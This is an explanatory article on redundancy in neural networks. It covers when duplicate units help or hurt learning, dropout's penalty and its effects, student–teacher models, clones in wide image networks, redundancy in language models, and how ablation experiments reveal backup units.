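With synaptic noise, the best number of copies is about 15, and 256 copies do slightly worse than one. With n copies, the useful change in the output and the synaptic noise both grow as √n, so extra copies no longer improve the ratio between them. The useful change reduces the squared error in proportion to its size, but noise increases the error in proportion to its square, so beyond the best number of copies the harm grows faster than the benefit.

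Synaptic noise limits the useful number of copies only in networks where adding synapses lets more of that noise reach the output. If the network divided each copy's output by √n, synaptic noise in the output would stay constant as copies were added. The error would then keep falling towards a floor, and there would be no best size.

The learning rule can also cancel the benefit of size. Raman and O'Leary (2021), in *Frozen algorithms*, consider trial-and-error rules that change all the synapses at random and reverse the change if performance gets worse. Such a rule needs only one measure of overall success, which makes it plausible for a brain. However, a random change rarely lies close to the gradient when there are many synapses. Even with harmful changes reversed, the average correlation with the gradient is about √(2/(πN)) for N synapses, or 0.08 for 100 synapses and 0.008 for 10,000.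 In the example with n copies, the output becomes √n times as sensitive to a change along the gradient, but the average correlation falls by a factor of √n, so the copies bring no gain. Raman and O'Leary conclude that redundancy helps when the rule's accuracy declines more slowly than this with size, although the benefit may appear only in extremely large networks.

### When one pathway fails early

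A pathway that temporarily receives no learning signal is a more serious early problem than noise that averages out to zero. Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel studied a biological version in 1963. They closed one eye of young kittens and found a lasting loss of vision in that eye. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Michael Kleinman, Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto reproduced the effect with two parallel linear pathways.

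The two pathways, each with four layers of 100 units, together had to learn eight features. Kleinman and colleagues froze one pathway's weights for 150 passes through the data. When the freeze began at the start of training, the other pathway learned all eight features. When it began at pass 400, the frozen pathway had already learned its share of the four strongest features and lost only the four weaker ones. A freeze at pass 750 had almost no effect. Networks with tanh or ReLU units behaved similarly.

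The network as a whole learned the correct mapping in every case, so the second pathway protected the output from the early fault. Once that pathway had removed the error, the blocked pathway had nothing left to learn. The network therefore had no second copy of the dominant pathway's features and would lose them all if that pathway failed later.

Another simulation shows that the blocked pathway could still learn. Kleinman and colleagues blocked one pathway for the first 200 passes and permanently prevented the other from carrying one feature. After the block ended, the first pathway learned that feature and no others. Similarly, in an experiment Ray Guillery published in 1972, an eye closed early in life later took over only the part of the visual field where the other eye was damaged.

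Misleading data is a different problem because it reaches both pathways. To study this, Kleinman and colleagues trained single deep linear networks to fill in the missing entries of a 100-by-100 table. Each network trained first on a table built from ten features, then on one built from five. In both stages, 2,000 of the 10,000 entries were visible. A three-layer network recovered if the switch came within about the first 10,000 passes. After a later switch, it kept unwanted features from the first table and predicted the missing entries less accurately. With 4,000 visible entries, it recovered even after a late switch. Misleading early data therefore did little harm if it ended before the network had learned much from it, or if enough good data followed.

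### Redundancy over the course of training

Random starting weights almost never produce exact duplicates, and the image networks that Chen and colleagues trained had fewer distinct units the longer training continued at a large step size. Much of the duplication therefore appeared too late to help early in training.

*Transitioning from global to local computational strategies during brain-machine interface learning* reports recordings from animals learning to control a device through their brain activity. Between the early and late phases of learning, redundancy rose among the neurons that controlled the device and fell among other recorded neurons. According to the paper, this is consistent with Takiyama and Okada's claim that redundancy speeds up learning. However, the increase may be a result of learning rather than a cause.

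None of these experiments isolates the effect of redundancy early in training. A direct test would give a network exact copies at the start, merge them after a few hundred steps, and compare it with a smaller network trained at the same effective step size. The two should learn equally well, according to the calculation for shared noise. If the copies started with different weights or received independent noise, any advantage would come from those differences.

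## How does dropout change the value of a copy?

In ordinary training, a copy that would help only if another unit failed does nothing to lower the loss. Dropout changes this by making units fail during training. The training program switches off each hidden unit with probability p, independently of the others and separately for each example. It divides the outputs of the remaining units by 1 − p, which keeps the layer's total output the same on average. At p = 0.5, for instance, the remaining outputs double. The gradient for that example changes only the weights of the units that are on. After training, all the units stay on and need no rescaling.

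Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, using a slightly different convention. They did not rescale the remaining outputs during training but halved the outgoing weights afterwards, which amounts to the same thing.

### The penalty for relying on one unit

Suppose hidden unit i contributes cᵢ to a linear output. Under dropout, it contributes cᵢ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and zero otherwise. Its average contribution is still cᵢ, and the variance is

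cᵢ²/(1 − p) − cᵢ² = cᵢ² p/(1 − p).

The units drop out independently, so their variances add up. The average squared error is the squared error of the average output plus this variance, so dropout adds

p/(1 − p) × (c₁² + … + cₙ²)

to the squared error. If the contributions add up to 1 and p = 0.5, the extra loss is 1 for one unit, 0.5 for two equal units and 0.25 for four. For the earlier pair of tanh units, the sum of squared outgoing weights is about 200 when the weights are 10.4 and −9.6, compared with 0.32 for the even split. Dropout therefore penalises cancelling pairs most of all.

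The penalty also holds the total below its target. The table shows the best compromise for a target of 1 and p = 0.5.

| Equal units | Extra loss if the total is 1 | Best total | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Without dropout, every row would have a loss of zero.

Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, derived the same penalty for nonlinear networks with dropout in the last hidden layer and tested how much of dropout's effect it explains. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on 1,000 handwritten digits, some with dropout and others with the penalty added to the loss. Both kinds reached similar accuracy on new digits, over 88%, while a network trained with neither reached 79%.

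The penalty determines how copies divide a signal in linear networks with two layers of weights, where step size and weight decay had no effect on the division. It can also reverse winner-takes-all in deeper networks if training drops whole pathways. A single pathway with a target of 1 then settles at a strength of 1 − p, where its output is correct whenever it is on. The average error is therefore p, which keeps pushing any weaker pathway beside it to grow. According to the growth equation, the weaker pathway eventually catches up at any depth, but this may take very long, and weight decay can eliminate it first. With p = 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, a weak three-layer pathway grows only if its layer weights exceed about 0.005.

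### What the original experiments measured

Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout to prevent co-adaptation, not to create copies. Units are co-adapted when each is useful only in combination with particular other units. Such combinations can fit the training examples closely but fail on new ones. If dropout removes each of the other units half the time, a unit has to be useful in many different combinations.

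The evidence was mostly about accuracy on new data. The table gives error rates for four of the tasks.

| Task | Error without dropout | Error with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising speech sounds (TIMIT) | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| Photographs in 1,000 categories (ImageNet) | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| Sorting news articles by topic (Reuters) | 31.05% | 29.62% |

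On MNIST, the best published result for a standard network was 160 errors on 10,000 test digits. Dropout in the hidden layers reduced this to about 130, and dropping a fifth of the pixels as well reduced it to about 110. The dropout networks also had a limit on the length of each unit's incoming weight vector, so dropout may not account for all of the improvement.

None of these results measures co-adaptation directly. The closest evidence comes from images of first-layer features in networks trained on MNIST. Units trained with dropout responded to simple shapes like pen strokes, while those in an ordinary network were hard to interpret. These images do not show how many units carry the same information.

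Hinton and colleagues also compared dropout to a theory of sexual reproduction in which mixing genes favours functional redundancy, meaning that organisms achieve a function in several alternative ways, each using only a few genes. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) likewise describes dropout as promoting redundancy of features among units. Dropout therefore has a reputation both for making units more independent and for making them repeat one another.

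### Repeated signals and varied errors

Both descriptions can be right, because units can share a signal without sharing all their weights or all their errors. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) proves the claim about sharing for linear networks with one hidden layer. It defines a unit's contribution as the length of its incoming weight vector times the length of its outgoing one. The error depends only on the network's overall mapping, and the hidden units can divide that mapping among themselves in many ways. For a given sum of contributions, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. The paper also shows that an equal division is always possible without increasing the sum, so every network that minimises the dropout loss has hidden units with equal contributions.

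For networks that reconstruct their own input and use the same weights in both layers, the proof covers every local minimum at any drop rate above zero. In simulations with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units, the contributions quickly became equal, and faster at higher drop rates.

Two units can contribute equally without being duplicates. Suppose two hidden units together transmit feature A at strength 0.8 and feature B at strength 0.2. If each unit specialises in one feature, the squared contributions add up to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Suppose instead that the first unit has weights of 0.63 for A and 0.32 for B, both incoming and outgoing, and the second has 0.63 and −0.32. Each then contributes 0.5, so the squares add up to only 0.5. Both units carry both features, but their weight vectors are 53 degrees apart, so a search for near-duplicate weights would miss them. Neither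 unit can fully replace the other, because each also leaks some of A into B's output and some of B into A's, and these leaks cancel only when both units are on.

Where one unit would be enough, dropout's penalty favours exact duplicates, because it applies to each training example separately and is smallest when all the units contribute equally on every example. Zhang and Xu found a similar tendency in ReLU networks. With dropout, the hidden units' incoming weight vectors clustered in a few directions, even in networks whose weights would otherwise have stayed scattered near their random starting values.

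Dropout can also make the copies' errors more varied. In *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, Mori and Mignacco (2025) analyse two student units that learn to copy one teacher unit from examples with noisy labels. Each student's weight vector has a part that points along the teacher's and a random part that comes from the noise. Without dropout, both students train on the same examples and pick up similar random parts, so adding their outputs does not cancel the errors. With a drop rate of 32%, each student's partner is absent for about a third of the examples it trains on. This makes the random parts less correlated, which lowers r in the earlier formula for averaging copies, and the network makes smaller errors on new data. Each student is less closely aligned with the teacher because it receives fewer updates, but the gain from cancelling errors outweighs this.

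Dropout helps more when the labels are noisier. Mori and Mignacco derive a formula for the best drop rate early in training, when the starting weights are close to zero. For two students, one teacher and a step size of 1, it gives 9% without label noise, 23% for noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 66% for a standard deviation of 1. With four students, the 23% rises to 49%, because more copies can learn the same noise.

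### Dropout at the start of training

Dropout adds randomness to every training step, but it can make gradients more consistent early in training. Liu, Xu and colleagues found this in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (2023) when they trained a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet with a drop rate of 0.1. For roughly the first 1,000 steps, gradients from different batches pointed in more similar directions than they did without dropout, and they were closer to the gradient on the full data. After that, they were less accurate than gradients without dropout. Across several networks and training methods, dropout or a variant that skips whole blocks reduced the average error in gradient direction over the first 1,500 steps by 7% to 19%.

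This suggested using dropout only at the start of training. The small transformer reached 73.9% accuracy without dropout, 67.9% with dropout throughout and 74.3% with early dropout. Early dropout also lowered the final training loss, so the network fitted its training data better. Other small networks gained 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points from early dropout, and up to 0.9 from skipping blocks early in training. The gains are small but larger than the typical variation between runs, about 0.14 points.

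Steadier gradients explain this benefit better than redundancy does. Early dropout stopped helping when the batch size rose to 8,192, as expected if it works by reducing batch noise, because large batches already have little of it. Exact copies that share an error signal also do not change the signal-to-noise ratio, so they could not have steadied the gradients by themselves. Once dropout ends, the penalty on uneven contributions ends too, and nothing in the loss preserves the copies. However, Liu and colleagues did not count similar units or remove any, so their experiments do not rule out a contribution from redundancy. The experiments also do not fully explain why dropout makes early gradients steadier.

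Early dropout did not help a larger transformer that already tended to overfit, that is, to fit its training examples much better than new ones. For such networks, Liu and colleagues tried the reverse schedule, which skipped blocks only after the first 50 passes through the data. Accuracy rose from 81.6% to 82.3%.

### Language models and single-pass training

Language models learn to predict missing or upcoming words in text. The 2012 experiments used a drop rate of 0.5 in the hidden layers, but prominent language models from 2019 and 2020, including BERT and GPT-2, used 0.1. The 2023 report on LLaMA mentions no dropout. One reason is that developers had so much text that a model could train on each passage only once. A model gains little from memorising a passage it will not train on again, so dropout has little overfitting to prevent, while its penalty and noise still hinder learning.

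Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with BERT and two sizes of Pythia, a family of models that predict the next word. After a single pass through the data, models trained without dropout had lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering, but only marginally better on a test of logical inference. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion weights, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3.

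Early dropout, applied for the first 35% of training, was also worse than no dropout. This counts against the idea that steadier gradients always help, because batches of only 32 passages for the smaller Pythia model and 4 for the larger one should have produced plenty of noise to reduce. But the drop rate and the length of the dropout phase may have suited these models poorly.

Dropout may create copies of stored facts. In the same study, Liu, Bauer and Manning tried to change facts that the BERT models had learned. An editing method that adjusts the weights succeeded more often in the model trained without dropout. The researchers suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, all of which an edit would have to change. But they did not locate any copies, and a second method, which changes the model's internal activity instead of its weights, worked equally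 well with and without dropout.

The advice to omit dropout depends on having enough fresh text. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) proposed using no dropout on the first pass through the data and raising the rate as the data repeat. *No Train No Gain* (2023) says that even the largest models are typically trained on a single pass, but that dropout is known to help when pretraining data repeat. According to *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), developers now often reuse high-quality text because new text is running short, although the gains diminish with each pass.

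That paper proposes dropping tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of units. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also addresses overfitting by varying how the model has to predict each passage, and leaves the network's design unchanged. Overfitting is a problem again, but these remedies do not restore the value that unit dropout gives to copies, because a missing token affects every copy that takes it as input.

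### Features lost to copies

Units that repeat one feature have less room for others. The theorem by Mianjy and colleagues gives the cost in a linear network. Once h hidden units share the work equally, the dropout penalty is

p/(1 − p) × (s₁ + s₂ + …)²/h,

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the strengths of the features. This reduces every feature's strength by the same amount, so weak features reach zero first. Take two features with target strengths of 1 and 0.2, and p = 0.5. Two hidden units could transmit both perfectly without dropout. With dropout, the best they can do is to transmit the strong feature at 0.67 and drop the weak one entirely. With ten units, the strengths are 0.9 and 0.1, and the weak feature survives only if there are more than four units.

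Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, reach a similar conclusion by treating a layer as a noisy communication channel. A layer that could carry an amount of information C without noise can carry only about C(1 − p) at a drop rate of p. It uses the rest of its capacity for redundancy, which lets it recover the information the dropped units carried.

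Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured the loss of features in networks with 16 to 128 hidden units, trained on three parity tasks of four bits each at dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. They used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the hidden activity into features. They then counted the "effective" number of features, which gives less weight to features that account for little of the activity. Four features with equal shares of the activity count as four, but four with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about 2.6.

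Dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to half and also lowered accuracy. The number of features fell sharply in narrow networks and less in wide ones. Bereska and colleagues propose that copies were using up scarce units, which would fit this pattern, but they call the experiment exploratory and did not measure how many units carried each feature. Dropout might instead have prevented the networks from learning some features. Parity is a demanding test in this respect because its answer depends on all the bits, and units that each respond to part of the pattern are useful only in combination.

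## Why do very wide networks form copies, and do the copies improve accuracy?

In a narrow layer, copies take up units that the network could use for other features. A very wide layer can have more units than the task has features, which leaves room for copies. Training might make the spare units repeat features the network has already learned, or fit them to noise in the data.

### A student with more units than its teacher

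Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, studied this choice in a model where the number of units the task requires is known. A fixed teacher network with one hidden layer of M units labels random inputs, and each label is the teacher's output plus random noise. The student network has K hidden units, at least as many as the teacher, and trains on one new example at a time. Its error is half the average squared difference between its output and the teacher's noise-free output. Most results use an S-shaped activation function similar to tanh.

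Training soon reaches a long plateau, where the error barely falls. During the plateau, every student unit resembles every teacher unit to about the same degree, so the student units are nearly copies of one another. Then each student unit specialises to match a single teacher unit, and the error drops sharply. According to *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks* (2019), an earlier paper by the same group, label noise has almost no effect until the student leaves the plateau.

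The fate of the surplus units depends on whether the output weights can change. If these weights are all fixed at 1 in both the student and the teacher, two copies of one teacher unit contribute twice as much as they should, so the student can't split that unit's output between them. In the earlier paper's example with two teacher units and three student units, two student units matched the teacher's and the weights of the third shrank to zero. With five student units, some formed pairs with opposite incoming weights, whose outputs cancel.

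These surplus units add nothing useful to the output, but the noise in each label keeps disturbing their weights. For small steps, the final error is

(ησ²/2π) × (K − M + M/√3),

where η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the label noise. With M = 2, the second bracket rises from 1.15 at K = 2 to 4.15 at K = 5. A surplus unit adds 1 to the bracket and a useful unit only 0.58. The surplus unit's weights are close to zero, where the S-shaped curve is steepest, so a small disturbance changes its output more.

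The error still rose with K when Goldt and colleagues used larger batches or replaced the random inputs with MNIST images. Weight decay never improved a student with surplus units. Setting the step size to 1/K made the increase smaller but did not prevent it. With that step size and M = 2, the formula gives a relative error of 0.58 at K = 2 and 0.83 at K = 5, and the error approaches 1 for very large students. With small training sets, however, the best student had more units than the teacher.

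### Training both layers

Larger students with S-shaped units reach lower errors when their output weights are trained too. In a run with two teacher units and five student units, two student units matched one teacher unit and three matched the other. Within each group, the output weights added up to roughly the teacher's output weight, as the merging rule requires. Goldt and colleagues call this the denoising solution, because the student's output is a weighted average of several estimates of each teacher unit. For a teacher with one unit and small training steps, they find that the error is proportional to 1/K, where K is the number of student units, so a student with five copies has a fifth of the error of a student with one unit.

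In the calculation behind this result, however, the gain comes from a smaller effective step rather than from averaging out errors. All copies of a teacher unit have identical incoming weights and therefore identical errors, which averaging can't cancel. With K copies, each has an output weight of 1/K, so the gradient for its incoming weights is K times smaller, and any change in those weights has only 1/K of the effect on the output. Together, the copies move the output K × 1/K² = 1/K times as far as a single unit would. A single unit trained with a step size of η/K would reach the same error.

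For small steps, each hidden unit adds an error proportional to its squared output weight times the average squared slope of its activation function. Dropout also penalises uneven contributions through a sum of squares, so both effects favour spreading the computation across many units. The table gives the error, in multiples of ησ²/2π, for a teacher with two units and output weights of 1.

| Student units | Output weights fixed | Both layers trained, work divided evenly |
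|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 3.15 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 4.15 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 7.15 | 0.29 |

Large students don't always reach the values in the last column. Some stay for a long time on a plateau where one teacher unit has more copies than another. Goldt and colleagues explain that this uneven split has only slightly higher error than an even one, so training does little to move the student away from it. With eight student units, for example, a five-three split has an error only 7% higher than a four-four split.

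### Why ReLU copies bring no gain

In ReLU networks, training both layers stops the error from rising as K grows but does not make it fall. Goldt and colleagues suggest that this may be because ReLU units do not specialise. Several ReLU units can together reproduce the teacher without each matching one teacher unit, so the student need not form groups of copies.

The rescaling property of ReLU units suggests another reason. An S-shaped unit has to match the teacher's incoming weights in full, so K equal copies need output weights of 1/K, whose squares add up to 1/K. A ReLU copy can make the same contribution with an output weight of 1/√K and incoming weights 1/√K times the teacher's. The squared output weights then add up to 1 for any K, so extra copies don't reduce the error.

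Training from small random weights leads to this less useful arrangement. With small steps, gradient descent barely changes the difference between a ReLU unit's squared output weight and the squared length of its incoming vector. Both squared values start near zero, so they stay nearly equal. The better arrangement instead needs a long incoming vector and a small output weight.

When Goldt and colleagues fixed the output weights at 1/K and trained only the incoming weights, the error fell as K grew. They also checked that a network starting with the resulting weights would keep them if both layers were then trained. However, training both layers from small random weights never produced this solution.

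### Clones in image networks

The student–teacher model has one hidden layer and a task of known size. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) looked for copies in deep image networks, where nobody knows how many features the task requires. They trained networks of different widths and focused on the last hidden layer.

Doimo and colleagues took the widest network for each task, kept a random group of neurons in its last hidden layer, and set the rest to zero without retraining any weights. They measured the test error of 500 random groups of each size. Small groups did badly but improved quickly with more neurons. Above a certain size, a group did about as well as a complete network whose last hidden layer had that many neurons. They call a group above this size a clone.

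| Task | Neurons in the last layer | Approximate size of a clone | Clones that fit in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digit (MNIST) | 512 | 50 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 100 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 200 | 5 |

Clones shared three properties. Each fitted the training data almost perfectly by itself. A linear formula could reconstruct the whole layer's activity from the clone's with very little error, and the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between neurons. Smaller groups of neurons gave larger, correlated errors because they lacked features that many other neurons carried.

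A clone is a group of neurons, and the individual neurons in it don't need duplicates elsewhere. Suppose the layer carries two features, and each neuron responds to its own mixture of them. Any two neurons with different mixtures are enough to recover both features, so the layer is highly redundant even if no two neurons are alike. In the networks that Doimo and colleagues studied, the last layer's estimated intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways its activity varies) was only about 2, 12 and 14 for the three tasks.

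### How much accuracy do clones add?

Once a group of neurons was larger than a clone, the gap between its test error and the limiting error shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of neurons, so quadrupling the group halved the gap. The spread of an average of independent estimates falls at the same rate, as the variance formula predicts for r = 0. Doimo and colleagues conclude that a wide network averages its clones and becomes more accurate as their number grows.

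The square-root rule is weaker evidence for this than the uncorrelated reconstruction errors are. Averaging n independent estimates reduces their squared error in proportion to 1/n, and it isn't obvious whether classification error should follow that rule or the square-root rule. Doimo and colleagues also cite Geiger and colleagues, who found that error fell in proportion to 1/width in networks trained without weight decay.

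The fitted rule also depends on the limit that the error is assumed to approach as width grows. Doimo and colleagues used the error of an ensemble of wide networks as this limit. For DenseNets, one of their families of image networks, the average test errors on CIFAR-10 were 8.4%, 6.1%, 4.9%, 4.3% and 4.0% as the width rose from 88 to 1,408 in four doublings. If the limit is 3.7%, the error above that limit halves with every doubling, as the 1/width rule predicts.

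Most of the accuracy gain in this series came before the network was wide enough to hold several clones. Estimates of the clone size in DenseNets range from about 170 to 350 neurons. Widening the network from 88 to 352 neurons reduced the error by 3.5 percentage points, while widening it fourfold again reduced the error by only 0.9 points.

When Doimo and colleagues widened only the last layer of a narrow network, its test error stayed about the same. When they kept the last layer of a DenseNet at 128 neurons and widened the earlier layers, the error fell much as before. Sixteen of these 128 neurons were then enough to fit the training data. These results agree with the rule for noisy hardware that copies can't remove an error from an earlier layer they all share.

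### The conditions for clones

Clones formed late in training. In a run on CIFAR-10 that lasted 200 passes through the data, the correlations between the reconstruction errors fell gradually until about pass 160. By then the full network classified every training image correctly, but random groups of 128 and 256 neurons reached zero training error only between passes 160 and 180.

Doimo's thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), reports that test error fell from 4.8% to 3.9% in this late phase, and from 19.4% to 17.6% in a similar run on CIFAR-100. These gains cannot be credited to the clones alone, because the step size was shrinking at the same time, which reduces gradient noise whether or not clones form. Under the schedule used for CIFAR-10, the step size fell from about 0.01 at pass 160 to about 0.002 at pass 180. The clones also appeared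 too late to help the network learn from noisy signals early in training.

Doimo and colleagues found that clones did not form without weight decay in two families of networks trained on CIFAR-10, even when the networks were wide enough. Without it, the error of random groups no longer followed the square-root rule, and the correlations between reconstruction errors stayed high throughout training.

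Clones did not form on ImageNet either, although those networks did have weight decay. The largest had 8,192 neurons in its last layer but still misclassified about 8% of its training images. Even half of these neurons could not reconstruct the rest of the layer well. Doimo and colleagues conclude that the layer was still too narrow to hold all the relevant features more than once. Accuracy on ImageNet still rose from 77.6% at the standard width to 79.5% at four times that width, so clones can't be the only reason that width helps.

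### Why would clones need weight decay?

Weight decay removes weaker parallel pathways in deep linear networks, but clones can survive it because they share the earlier layers. This sharing doesn't explain why clones need weight decay.

One conjecture is that weight decay removes the differences that would otherwise keep neurons from carrying the same information. Each neuron starts with random weights, and much of this random pattern has nothing to do with the task. Without weight decay, traces of it can remain after training. At the settings used for CIFAR-10, including momentum, weight decay alone would shrink a weight to less than a hundred-millionth of its starting value. The neurons would then carry little besides the features the task requires.

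This fits Doimo's explanation of why clones form. He argues that the task largely determines the intrinsic dimension of the last layer, so neurons added to a wide layer must repeat information the layer already carries. However, his experiments compared training with and without weight decay and did not track the random part of the weights, so they do not test the conjecture.

Some kinds of copies can form without weight decay, as they did in the students in the denoising solution. Strong weight decay might remove such copies, as it can with tanh units.

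### Random subsets of pretrained networks

A weaker kind of redundancy does occur in networks trained on ImageNet. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) kept random subsets of neurons from the layer before the output and trained a new linear classifier on each subset for a task other than ImageNet. With 20% of that layer's neurons in a ResNet-50, a standard image network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of the full layer's. Different random subsets of the same size did about equally well, so the useful information was spread across the layer, which Nanda and colleagues call diffused redundancy.

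How many neurons a task needs varies widely. The table gives the share needed to keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flower species | Cat and dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 30% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 10% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 5% | 20% | 20% | 5% |

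The results for ResNet-50 are compatible with the absence of clones in the same type of network, because Nanda and colleagues used an easier test, which a layer can pass without containing any clones. They trained new output weights for every subset of neurons, so the remaining neurons could make up for some of what was missing. They also accepted some loss of accuracy and used different tasks from the one the network had learned. Doimo and colleagues kept the original output weights and required a clone to fit nearly all the training data.

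Diffused redundancy depends on width. It gradually disappeared when Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 with narrower final layers. With eight neurons in the layer, a subset needed about 90% of them to match the full layer. Once k exceeded roughly 20% of the layer, a random set of k neurons did about as well as the k strongest principal components, the directions in which the layer's activity varies most. This suggests that large random subsets work because they capture most of the variation that matters, much as different mixtures of A and B do.

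Dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8 left diffused redundancy almost unchanged, even though dropout's penalty favours spreading features across units. A penalty on correlations between neurons also had little effect. Nanda and colleagues suggest that this redundancy may be inevitable in a wide enough layer, which would leave little for dropout to add.

Removing neurons lowered accuracy mostly on a few classes, so a subset of neurons that does well on average can still do badly on some classes.

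### Tests on language models

Recent tests on language models have mostly examined text embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a passage. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Takeshita and colleagues, who randomly removed up to half of these numbers and found that performance on text search and classification fell only slightly. This result is the closest match to the experiments on image networks.

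Results are less uniform when embeddings are cut to their first few numbers instead of a random subset. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025), two models classified texts almost as well with eight numbers, about 0.2% of the original, but E5-large lost about 13 points when its embeddings were cut to 128 numbers, 12.5% of the original. Search and similarity tasks suffered more than classification. A task that sorts texts into a few categories can therefore make an embedding look more redundant than it is.

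Surplus dimensions are not always copies. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) tested models that embed both images and text. Removing random directions from the embeddings usually reduced accuracy at classifying images, but removing the same number of directions that the researchers had identified as noise did not. The noise directions were unused for this task, and the rest were not fully redundant.

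None of these studies tested whether groups of neurons differ only by independent noise, so they do not show that language models contain clones. If clones require a training error of zero, as they did in the image networks, large language models are unlikely to form them. Their training typically uses each passage only once or a few times, and they cannot predict every next word correctly because many passages have several plausible continuations.

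Language models do contain redundancy on a much smaller scale. Shilov, Fel and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, each in a different layer, that make words starting with a vowel more likely after "an" (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, 2026). Removing any one of them had almost no effect, but removing several at once began to disrupt the prediction. Removing all six changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by 0.42 on average, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing.

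These six neurons support one another, but they are very different from a clone because this function depends on those particular six among the 86,016 neurons in their layers. A random half of the neurons in those layers would include only three of the six on average, whereas almost any large enough group of neurons in a wide image layer can serve as a clone.

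## What happens when parts of a trained network are removed?

The six Llama neurons that favour vowel words after "an" look unimportant when removed one at a time, and only removing them together shows that they matter. A network can survive the loss of a part because the part was useless, because a duplicate was already doing the same work, because a backup takes over after the removal, or because further training teaches the remaining parts to do the missing part's job.

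### Removing parts singly and together

Removing two parts separately and then together distinguishes the first three explanations. The table shows the share of a signal that the network loses in each case. In the last row, the second part processes the output of the first.

| The two parts | First removed | Second removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both useless | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Duplicates that share the work equally | 50% | 50% | 100% |
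| Main part and backup | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Two links in a chain | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These differences can disappear if the experimenter measures accuracy instead of the signal. If a classifier needs only half of the signal to give the right answer, its accuracy stays the same when either duplicate is removed and collapses when both are, just as it would with a main part and its backup. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter has to check whether the second part contributes more after the first is removed, as only a backup does.

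To guard against the fourth explanation, researchers should test the network before any retraining, because a few more passes through the data may let it make up for the loss of even a part that had no duplicate or backup.

The measured effect of removing a part also depends on how it is removed. Most experimenters set the part's output to zero, which can make an uninformative part look important. For example, a unit that always outputs 5 carries no information, but setting it to zero disturbs every later unit that receives its output. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs avoids this error, because the average is also 5.

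### Duplicate filters

Experimenters can also compare the weights of single units directly. RoyChowdhury and colleagues trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and found more near-duplicates in wider networks. The table gives the number of groups at several dropout rates after linking every pair of first-layer units with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

| First-layer units | No dropout | Rate 0.2 | Rate 0.5 | Rate 0.8 |
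|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 95 | 95 | 97 |
| 500 | 277 | 272 | 290 | 285 |
| 1,000 | 356 | 365 | 368 | 384 |

Without dropout, merging every group would remove 9% of the units in the narrowest network and 64% in the widest. The number of groups still rose with width, so wider layers also learned new features. Many of these were finer versions of features in narrower layers. A detector for brown might be replaced by separate detectors for auburn and chestnut.

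Dropout slightly reduced duplication in most cases, which is compatible with its penalty because units can share features without having nearly parallel weights.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues also followed the filters of one 500-unit network during training. The filters started almost at right angles to one another. Groups of similar filters appeared at the first sharp drop in the loss, then gradually became more distinct, though some similarity remained at the end. In the student networks of Goldt and colleagues, units also resembled one another on the plateau and specialised afterwards. But in the image networks that Chen and colleagues trained for much longer, duplication built up late.

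The best evidence that the fully connected networks contained real duplicates comes from comparing merging with deletion. RoyChowdhury and colleagues merged each group of similar filters into one. In another copy of the network, they deleted the same number of filters, choosing those with the smallest weights. Merging reduced accuracy less than deletion did, as expected if the surplus filters carry the same signal as their partners. In convolutional networks, deletion worked at least as well as merging, so the surplus filters there were probably closer to useless than to duplicated.

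### Prunable and redundant units

Casper and colleagues counted two kinds of surplus unit in much larger networks. To count prunable units, they switched off random sets of units and recorded how many they could remove before 20% of the network's answers on test images changed. To count redundant units, they measured how many directions accounted for 95% of the variation in each layer's activity and treated the remaining units as surplus. They made both counts in networks ranging from a quarter to four times the standard width.

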